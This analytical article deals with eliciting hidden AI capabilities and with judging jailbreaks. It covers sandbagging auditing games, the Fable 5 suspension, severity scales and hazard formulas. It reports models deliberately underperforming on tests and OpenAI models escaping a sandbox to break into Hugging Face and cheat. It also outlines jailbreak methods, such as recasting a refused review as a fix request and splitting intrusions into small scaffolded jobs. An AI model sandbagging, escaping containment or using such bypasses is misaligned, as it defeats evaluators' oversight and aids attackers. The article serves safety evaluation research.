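So the 2025 failure resulted partly from how the researchers had steered the models. But an auditor couldn't easily use the new method, because Le and colleagues took the honest values for these models from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation.

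### The UK auditing games

In the password experiments, researchers knew which models were hiding capabilities. An auditor has to identify such models without flagging ones that are simply weak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK's AISI and its partners tested this. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging.

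Two of the five models deliberately underperformed. Cedar, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, imitated the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many kinds of task. Oak did so only on hacking challenges that gave it tools in the usual format. The other three did not underperform deliberately, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages.

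In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar.

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they resembled those of a real, weaker model. Prompting didn't reliably distinguish Cedar from honest models, which often improved just as much, sometimes in response to irrelevant prompts. Activation probes, simple detectors trained to recognise deception, flagged Cedar. But they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

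The third honest model, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked much larger than it was. The blue team expected more from a model of that apparent size and took its ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging. Expectations based on a model's size or its developer's reputation can therefore make real inability look deliberate.

In the second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct answer to a task restored its full performance on that task, and the team correctly identified it. The team also cleared an honest model but wrongly cleared Oak, so it finished with two correct out of five. It had run out of time to try the same training on the hacking challenges, where later analysis showed that one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

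Other kinds of training were less reliable. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, but hardly at all with Oak, which was sandbagging on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals to almost zero but recovered none of the hidden ability and usually lowered scores, so a helpful-only model can still be sandbagging.

Fine-tuning on the test task also raised the scores of some honest models. One gained 10 points on a science test, and several reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe by repeating the winning moves from the example, which worked because the opponent always played the same way. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain from fine-tuning must have come from something other than undoing the sandbagging.

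Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. That makes sense when testing how dangerous a model could be, because the tester wants the highest score the model can reach, and why it scored low earlier matters less. But detection still matters, because a model that deliberately hides an ability is a problem in itself.

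The game doesn't provide a general success rate, because it involved one blue team and two sandbaggers in the final set. Both sandbaggers were trained directly to underperform. A model that reasons about when to underperform might reveal this in its transcripts, or it might adapt to the tester's methods.

### What a failed recovery shows

When none of these methods raises a score, the tester has evidence that the model can't do the task, but a method they didn't try might still raise it. For example, in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep quiet about software flaws that a weaker reviewer would miss. The original model found 71% of these flaws. The new one reported none, even after ten rounds of questioning by another model. Yet it still identified the flaws in its private reasoning, which the testers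 in this scenario couldn't see, about as often as the original model had.

Three kinds of light training raised the score to only 3–8%. After eight times as much training on unrelated conversations, the model reported 40% of the flaws, and with still more training its answers became incoherent. A tester who stopped after the light training might have concluded that the model could barely do the task.

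This kind of training can damage a model. The lighter training on unrelated conversations cut the original, honest model's score from 71% to 32%, so an evaluator who relied on it would have underestimated that model's ability. Evaluators can check for this by applying the same training to a similar model whose ability they know.

They can also test the recovery method on locked models to learn how often it works. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the model has a hidden ability, and the method uncovers such abilities with probability $r$. If the method never teaches a missing ability, the chance that the model is still hiding one after a failed attempt is:

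$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

If the odds are even that a model is hiding an ability, a failed attempt with a method that recovers hidden abilities 95% of the time lowers the chance to about 5%. With a method that works 40% of the time, the chance is still about 38%. The success rate $r$ is hard to choose because it may be much higher on password-locked models than on models that hide abilities for other reasons.

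A negative result therefore means little unless the testers list the methods they tried and the resources they spent. For misuse, it may be enough that the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. A negative result is less reassuring about a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

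Fine-tuning also becomes less useful as models become more capable than the people testing them. If a model could find a kind of software flaw that no human knows about, nobody could write a correct example to train it on. Reinforcement learning needs only someone who can recognise a correct answer, but if the model consistently avoids giving one, there is nothing to reward.

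## Finding the cause of a dangerous result after release

When a model scores low before release, testers have to ask what they might have missed. After release, the developer usually starts with a dangerous result that someone outside the company has demonstrated. The developer then has to find out, often within days, whether the result came from a bypass or a better setup, or whether the model would have done the same for anyone who asked.

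The investigator first needs to reproduce the result, using the same checkpoint, prompts, tools and classifiers as on the day of the report. Developers update classifiers often, so a company that doesn't keep the old ones may be unable to reproduce the result. The number of attempts also matters, since a result that appears once in 500 runs is a much weaker finding than one that appears every time. Any work the outsider did by hand matters too, because a security expert who picked the one good answer out of thirty and then repaired it contributed part of the danger.

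### Running the task four ways

Once the result repeats, the investigator runs the same task with the safeguards on and off, each time with a plain setup and then with the outsider's setup. Weaker models that the public can already use get the same task, with their own safeguards on. Here are invented results for a case in which an outsider reported 70 successes in 100 runs:

| | Plain setup | Outsider's setup |
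|---|---|---|
| New model, safeguards on | 10 | 20 |
| New model, safeguards off | 30 | 70 |
| Older public model, safeguards on | 5 | 55 |

The new model succeeds 10 times with its safeguards on and a plain setup, so 10 of the 70 points need neither a bypass nor elicitation. Removing the safeguards adds 20 points by itself, and the outsider's setup adds 10 by itself. That makes 40. The other 30 points appear only when the bypass and the setup come together:

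$$\text{interaction} = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{bypass only}} - S_{\text{setup only}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 70 - 30 - 20 + 10 = 30$$

Of the 70 points, 14% are due to neither method, 29% to the bypass alone, 14% to elicitation alone and 43% to the two combined. Restoring the safeguards would lower the score by 50 points, and taking away the outsider's tools would lower it by 40. Both drops include the 30 points due to the combination, so it's better to report those separately than to include them in one of the other shares.

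The bottom row can change the conclusion. With the outsider's setup, the older model succeeds 55 times in 100 without any bypass, so an attacker could already get most of the same results without the new model. The bypass accounts for 50 points of the new model's score in that setup, which the developer needs to know to judge its safeguards. To judge the danger, the developer needs to know that the new model adds only 15 points to what attackers could do before.

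Small samples make these estimates unreliable. The 30-point interaction has a standard error of about 8 points with 100 runs in each cell. With only 10, the standard error rises to about 26 points, and the investigator learns almost nothing about how the two causes combine.

The test result also depends on how the investigator turns the safeguards off. Reusing the outsider's bypass shows what it gave the outsider, while using a helpful-only version shows what a better bypass might give the next person. With Claude Fable 5, a success in the top row may also have come from Opus 4.8, which answers flagged requests.

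### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same underlying model. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, later read their report at Anthropic's request. In her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

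ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first. Amazon called Trump administration officials on Thursday evening, two days after the release. At least five other companies called between then and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving any details of the threat.

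The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users by about 10 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

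The letter to Anthropic gave no specifics, so the government's reasons are known mostly from what officials said afterwards. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, as reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei refused and the administration then acted reluctantly. A source close to Anthropic disputes this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the company never refused to fix anything and nobody had given it details. A source on the government side complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and thought the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

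Another official made a remark to Axios that is more relevant to the cause, saying that the administration didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the particular flaws in Amazon's report hardly mattered. Officials were worried about the capability behind the safeguards, and someone had just shown that the safeguards could fail.

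Most of the outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the response was far out of line with the report, since the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order. But Moussouris says she is the only outside expert who has read the report, so the others presumably relied on her account, Anthropic's, or the press.

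### Whether it was a bypass at all

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, argues that this wasn't a jailbreak and that the system worked as intended. Anthropic's categories partly support him. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. Anthropic considers fixing simple or already identified flaws benign and doesn't intend to block it. It classes finding flaws that other models can also find as "low-risk dual use". It would mostly like to allow this too, but blocks a large fraction of such requests as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

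The model seems to have refused the review request because of the safety margin and answered the repair request as ordinary service. But the two requests have much the same result, because a model can't repair a flaw without finding it first. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, meaning that it reached into the safety margin but didn't unblock anything Anthropic considers really harmful.

The demonstration code fits that description less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and expects Fable 5 to block it. The boundary is blurry here too, because a script that tests a patch often has to trigger the flaw, and the same few lines can be the start of an attack. The patches don't count as a bypass, because Anthropic never meant the safeguards to stop them. The demonstration code probably does count as one, although it was a single case and nobody has described it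 as a finished weapon.

### What the comparison with weaker models can show

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the report, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 identified the same ones. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had already said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, released on the day of the order, that public models found such flaws without needing a bypass.

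If this is right, the value in the bottom row of the table is as high as the value in the bypass row for these particular outputs, and the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. The argument is strong but limited. Kimi K2.7 matters more than the others because it is an open model that people already have copies of, and no order to an American company can recall those copies.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself, though, when it badly needed this answer. It chose the models and named them in its post, but did not report how many attempts each one had, how the prompts were worded, or how many wrong answers came with the right ones. The number of wrong answers matters because a model that marks forty places in a program as suspicious will "identify" a flaw that is in any one of them. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, which makes a plain error less likely.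 It also reports that the government's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that judgment is about the safeguards, and CAISI has not, on Anthropic's account, confirmed the comparison. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, but admits that this view rests on very limited knowledge of the specifics.

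A more serious weakness is that the Amazon researchers gave the models code already known to be flawed. Finding a flaw in such code is far easier than searching a large program that may contain none, and an easy task can make unequal models look equal. For example, two models might both find every flaw in short files known to contain one, but in a program of a million lines, the stronger model might find half the flaws and the weaker one almost none. Some of the flaws were also public, so a model might have recognised them from its training data, though this can't explain success on the flaws the researchers planted.

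Mythos 5 is probably better than Opus 4.8 at harder work. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The two tie on Amazon's flaws because those flaws are too easy for the difference to show. So the tie shows that Amazon's researchers didn't reach the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but not that their method couldn't reach them.

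Anthropic could test fairly easily whether the bypass is as narrow as it says. It would use the same technique on Fable 5 for other kinds of offensive work and for flaws that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then compare the results with Mythos 5's on the same tasks. If the technique failed on all of them, Anthropic would be right. Anthropic's June 30 account describes no such experiment. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do this kind of work routinely, by reproducing each reported attack and its variants and trying them on models from across the industry.

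Other evidence on how far Fable 5's safeguards can be bypassed is indirect. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams attacked them for thousands of hours in total, and Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS notes that, according to Fable 5's model card, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. A bypass that is far from universal can still unlock more than Amazon's did. After Fable 5 returned, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. That supports Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, but it is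 weak evidence about narrow ones that anyone could find by accident when rewording a request.

On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get, and recalling the model was a very large response to them. Anthropic also objected that the same standard would halt all new releases across the industry. That follows if any narrow jailbreak is grounds for recall, but not if the government meant only models at the level of Mythos, which is what the official told Axios.

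### What the new classifier changed

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained an improved classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, passes the request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate for a single attempt is less protection than it sounds if someone can easily try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The 63% figure overstates the risk, because a hundred blocked requests in a row ought to attract attention. The 99% rate also covers only the technique in the report. A different wording might get through more or less often, and Anthropic gives no rate for variants.

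The classifier did not change the model. Tom's Hardware notes that Fable 5 can still identify the flaws in Amazon's report, and that the classifier only detects the request and diverts it. A fix like this lowers the values in the top row of the four-condition table but does not change those in the second row.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, but it didn't publish a rate, so outsiders can't weigh these false alarms against the 99%. Fable 5 already had a wider safety margin than any earlier Claude model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a search for recent jailbreak research on Fable 5 that was switched to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 finds the same flaws, as Anthropic says, then blocking the technique somewhat inconveniences legitimate users while barely hindering attackers. The new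 classifier makes more sense as a precaution against harder flaws, which Anthropic's comparison leaves out.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the Amazon finding was. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It borrows the idea from CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

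| Axis | Question | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns it into a running attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
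| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public, or as good as public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak scores lower if it takes an expert to sort the good answers from the bad. Ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models, and the scorer assumes that the attacker already has the recipe.

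The four scores add up to a level, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Scorers may raise the calculated level, for example when a narrow jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is.

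Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw that came to light in December 2021, to show that a finding's severity depends on what other tools can do. If someone had jailbroken a model into detecting the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the finding would have been severe. If the same jailbreak produced the same output today, the finding would drop to CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

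Comparing a result with what is already available elsewhere is a sensible way to decide what to fix immediately, because blocking an answer that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But it is a misleading measure of whether the safeguards worked. The classifier fails just as badly whether or not the answer is available elsewhere, and the same failure might matter a great deal on a harder flaw next month. Because each release raises the baseline for the next, a series of findings could also all score low while attackers' tools keep improving. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, had already called the choice of baseline an open question.

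The rule about zero also makes the score depend heavily on whether there is any capability gain, which the party with the most at stake is best placed to measure. Suppose a jailbreak scores 2 for breadth and 3 on each of the last two axes. With a capability gain of 0, it is CJS-0. With a gain of 1, the total is 9. By Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon finding would have a gain of zero, and the scorer would not consider that newspapers had printed the technique. If a tougher comparison found even a small gain, all the other axes would count.

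*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI head Gleave and his co-authors, describes developers who listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. Resilient Cyber doubts that people will trust the draft severity scale if it is owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer that an independent standards group run it. It also objects that the draft ignores where the model is deployed. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Security teams made this mistake with CVSS scores for software flaws, which don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped tying its repair deadlines to those scores.

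CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth is new, and measures whether the bypass works for one reply, a conversation or a long agentic task. Any such scale should include it, because Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbreak that barely affects a model's answers to single questions can reduce its ability much more over a long task.

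By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published its own version. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to the draft by Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum. The Forum's version rates capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3 each and keeps the moving baseline. Developers can no longer ignore a finding that scores zero for capability gain and should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings.

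The top of the new scale has also changed. A capability gain of 3 now means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards, whereas the bottom of the scale compares the model with other tools. This change accounts for the jailbreak tax, which Anthropic's draft left out, but full access to a moderately dangerous model and full access to an extremely dangerous one could both score 3. The Forum advises against relying on this version yet. It is taking comments until December 21, according to Kumari in *Explained*, and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks.

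### A campaign with both causes

No one has publicly tied an attack to the Fable 5 bypass. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* notes that only one of the report's cases, an attempt to copy the model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The report covers only cases that Anthropic detected and thought notable, so it is weak evidence that no other misuse occurred.

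In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, so the model took part in intrusions it should have refused. The group also built an automated scaffold around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small jobs, gave the model standard security tools and carried the results from one stage to the next. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and the model did most of the rest. The group got into a small number of the organisations it attacked.

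Nobody has published a four-condition test of this campaign, but the rough pattern is easy to guess. With the deception but no scaffold, the chatbot would have helped the attackers with one small task at a time, and people would have had to do the slow work of combining them. The model would probably have refused if the attackers had used the scaffold but described the work honestly. Most of the effect would then come from the interaction between the deception and the scaffold, and the question of whether bypass or elicitation was the real cause of the intrusions would have no useful answer.

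Dividing an attack into small jobs is both safeguard bypass and elicitation, because it hides the attack's purpose from the safeguards and helps an agent complete long tasks. An investigator could separate the two effects by running the scaffold on a helpful-only model, with and without the division. Such a model has few refusals to get past, so nearly any improvement there is elicitation. If the division helps the released model more than the helpful-only one, the extra help comes from hiding the purpose.

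The bottom row would also look different. In the Fable 5 dispute, other models could produce the same output on request. GTG-1002 mostly used hacking tools that anyone can get, so a skilled human team could have done the same with more people or more time. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. It is therefore fair to compare what the group achieved with what it could have achieved in the same weeks without the model, but that is much harder to reconstruct than a list of software flaws.

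Account records help an investigator find the cause less than one might expect. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a long list of techniques is no longer a sign of an expert. How dangerous users were also didn't track whether they used Claude Code, the API or the chat interface. The stage of the attack was more informative. Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to prepare, for example by writing malware, while only 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

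## Putting both quantities into a hazard estimate before release

An investigator can work backwards from a dangerous result that someone has already demonstrated. Before a release there is no such result, so the developer has to estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

$$P(\text{success}) = b \times s \times (1 - t)$$

Here $b$ is the chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards, $s$ is the model's success rate without safeguards in the best setup the attacker could afford, and $t$ is the jailbreak tax.

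Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 10% of the time in a plain setup and 40% of the time in a strong one. Bypassing the safeguards lowers either rate by 8% of its value, and the attacker has a 5% chance ($b$) of getting a bypass to work. (These numbers are invented, though the 8% loss is close to the average that Zhu and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking.) The attacker's chance of success is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.92, or 0.46%, with the plain setup and 1.84% with the strong one. If a universal jailbreak spreads, $b$ rises to 100%. If someone steals the weights, the attacker can train the refusals away and may lose no performance.

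| | Plain setup | Strong setup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a bypass | 0.46% | 1.84% |
| Universal jailbreak in circulation | 9.2% | 36.8% |
| Stolen or published weights | 10% | 40% |

The better setup multiplies the risk by 4, the universal jailbreak by 20, and the two together by 80. The tax matters much less, since cutting it to zero would only raise 1.84% to 2%. A developer with limited time before a launch should therefore spend most of it on $b$ and $s$.

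The hardest of the three numbers to estimate is $b$. Suppose 60 red-teamers, each about as capable as the attackers, work separately and all fail. If each had a 5% chance of succeeding, all 60 would fail less than 5% of the time, so 5% is a reasonable upper estimate. It is no longer reasonable once somebody shares a method that works. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to improve the company's internal red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, which would make such estimates more believable.

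The hazard estimate also depends on $b$ covering the attacker's whole effort, not a single request. If each of fifty independent requests had a 5% chance of getting through, the strong estimate would be about 34% instead of 1.84%, unless monitoring got the account banned first.

### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying averages like this assumes that the three numbers are independent, and they usually aren't. People who are good at getting past safeguards are probably also better than average at building agents. Suppose one attacker in twenty is skilled, always finds a bypass and always builds the strong setup, while the other nineteen never find a bypass and could only have built the plain setup. The average chance of success is then 1.84%. But a developer who multiplied the averages would use 11.5% for $s$ and get 0.53%, less than a third of the correct figure.

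The setup can also change the other two numbers. Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test on long agent tasks found an average tax of 40%, which would lower the strong estimate to 1.2%. A long run also gives a monitor more chances to detect the attack. But splitting an attack into small jobs hides its purpose, so the scaffold that raises $s$ may also raise $b$. The best remedy is to run the strong setup through a working bypass and use that score in place of $s \times (1-t)$, so that the developer only has to estimate $b$.

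Attackers aren't independent either. Suppose 100 attackers each have a 1.84% chance of success. If they succeed independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%, and the expected number of successes is 1.84. If they all rely on the same jailbreak, which has a 5% chance of existing, the expected number is still 1.84, but 95% of the time nobody succeeds, and 5% of the time about 37 people do. A developer who reports only the expected number would miss this difference, which matters a great deal for planning a response.

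Even a good estimate describes only success at a test task. Redwood Research breaks a capability evaluation into four steps: choose a measure of risk, build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, elicit the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolate to the real risk. The formula covers only elicitation and the safeguards. If the proxy is a written plan and the danger is a working weapon, most of the uncertainty is in the extrapolation.

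The estimate also doesn't measure uplift until someone subtracts what the attacker could have done without the model. CSIS recommends doing this separately for novices, experts, organisations and states. Developers have to choose what "without the model" means. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline in its threshold for helping novices create biological or chemical threats. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. Fixing the year avoids a problem with the jailbreak severity scales, whose moving baseline can hide a series of small increases.

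### Four ways to confuse the factors

Without safeguards, the model succeeds at the task in 10% of attempts with a plain setup and 40% with a strong one. A developer that tests only the protected model in a plain setup will see a success rate of about 0.5%, and may mistake refusals for an inability to do the task. The error becomes serious when the developer later removes the safeguards for trusted customers or publishes the weights, because users can then reach the higher rates with the same model.

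Treating a jailbroken public model's score as its ceiling also underestimates what the model can do. An outsider who uses a working jailbreak and one plain prompt gets 9.2%, while the model with its safeguards off scores 40% in the strong setup. The tax accounts for less than one percentage point of that gap, and the rest comes from tools the outsider didn't use. The 40% is not a ceiling either, because it depends on the best setup anyone had tried by then.

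The opposite confusion is to treat a gain from better tools as a safeguard failure. Suppose a security company builds a new scaffold, and the refusal-free success rate rises from 10% to 40%. The developer responds by strengthening its classifiers, which halves $b$ to 2.5%. The estimate falls from 1.84% to 0.92%, which is still twice the original 0.46%. If a universal jailbreak appears, attackers will succeed 36.8% of the time instead of 9.2%, however much the classifiers blocked before. Stronger classifiers may still be a good idea, but the developer first needs to correct $s$ and check whether the new value crosses a danger threshold.

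Patching a safeguard does not make the model less capable. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, left the model itself unchanged. If a patch stops a universal jailbreak, $b$ falls from 100% to perhaps 5% and the estimate falls from 36.8% to 1.84%. This reduces the risk, but $s$ is still 40%, and the next universal jailbreak would return the estimate to 36.8%. A developer that lowers its capability rating after a patch may also relax security around the weights, which the patch does not protect.

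### Two different upper bounds

All of this assumes that a person is using the model as a tool. Redwood Research calls the red-team testing behind such an estimate human-bounding elicitation, because it puts an upper bound on what a human attacker could get from the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation instead bounds what the model itself might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in tests.

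An incident in July 2026 shows why the second kind matters. According to CSIS, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. No malicious user had bypassed a safeguard to cause this, so an estimate built on $b$ would not have covered it, even if the developer had measured the jailbreak tax carefully.

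The human bound is fairly easy to check by comparing the red team's skills, labour and tools with the attacker's. It holds as long as the deployment stays the same. If outsiders publish a better scaffold, lone attackers can use it, but the red team keeps its lead over them if it tests again with that scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to have something attackers lack, such as the ability to fine-tune or a model without safety training. The bound then depends on keeping the weights secure, because anyone who stole them would gain the same advantages.

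They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, whose abilities are secret. A state may have little reason to struggle with a model that is worse than its own staff. It has much more reason if the model is cheaper than its staff or makes possible an attack on a scale that people couldn't manage.

The bound on the model's own behaviour is harder to establish. One of the two ways Redwood Research describes to argue for it is to prompt a helpful-only model and argue that its training has removed every reason to underperform. This is plausible for a general reluctance to do harm, which training would remove because it would show up in many tasks. It is much less plausible for a model that sandbags only on a few strategically important tests, because that behaviour might never appear during training.

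The developer then needs separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging selectively. For example, the developer might show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or that it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as expected. Redwood Research thought the models available at the time were too weak for targeted sandbagging. This is harder to assume now that Anthropic has found the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 planning to underperform in two test transcripts.

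The other way is to fine-tune the model on dangerous tasks, so that training penalises any underperformance. This works only if the model also underperforms on the tasks used for training. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for the final test. One of them is collusion, in which the model secretly cooperates with another AI. If the model sandbags only on collusion, that task has a 50% chance of ending up in the test half, and training would then not correct the sandbagging. The model would get a low score on collusion, and the developer would be wrongly reassured.

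So a developer can have a sound human bound and no useful bound on the model's own behaviour. If the developer reports only that the model "was fully elicited", readers can't tell which bound is meant.

### Margins, retests and matched budgets

Both bounds apply to the methods available when the developer ran the tests. To allow for later gains, a developer can act before the measured score reaches the danger threshold, test again as methods improve, or both.

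The size of the margin should depend on how long it has to last. If better scaffolds and prompts raise the score by $g$ points a month and the developer retests every $T$ months, the margin has to be at least:

$$\text{margin} = g \times T$$

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, scores rise by 2 points a month, and the next test is six months away. The margin has to be 12 points, so the developer should act at 38%. A model that scores 40% today would reach the threshold in five months, one month before the next test. Testing every three months would halve the margin. If the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model after a retest, so $T$ has no natural end and the margin has to cover every gain anyone later finds.

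This calculation assumes steady improvement, but gains often come in jumps, as with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. A developer therefore also needs triggers that don't depend on dates, such as a new scaffold that outperforms the one used in testing, a new tool in the product, or an outside result higher than the developer's own.

Anthropic once used a fixed buffer. Under its earliest policy, a model was supposed to be far enough from a dangerous threshold that a sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines raw computing power with algorithmic improvements, wouldn't take it there. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of changes to the policy that the tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It judged the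 risk of serious underestimation to be low.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with general requirements to match the effort expected from potential attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It said the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In hindsight a sixfold buffer looks too small, because some of the single improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed would have used up all of it.

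Barnett and Thiergart's deeper objection is that a buffer gives warning only if weaker, measurable "precursor" abilities appear well before the dangerous ones. They see little evidence that abilities arrive in this order. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once, so that a model has neither at one test and both at the next. This is a good argument against relying on a buffer alone, but it doesn't show that a smaller buffer would be better.

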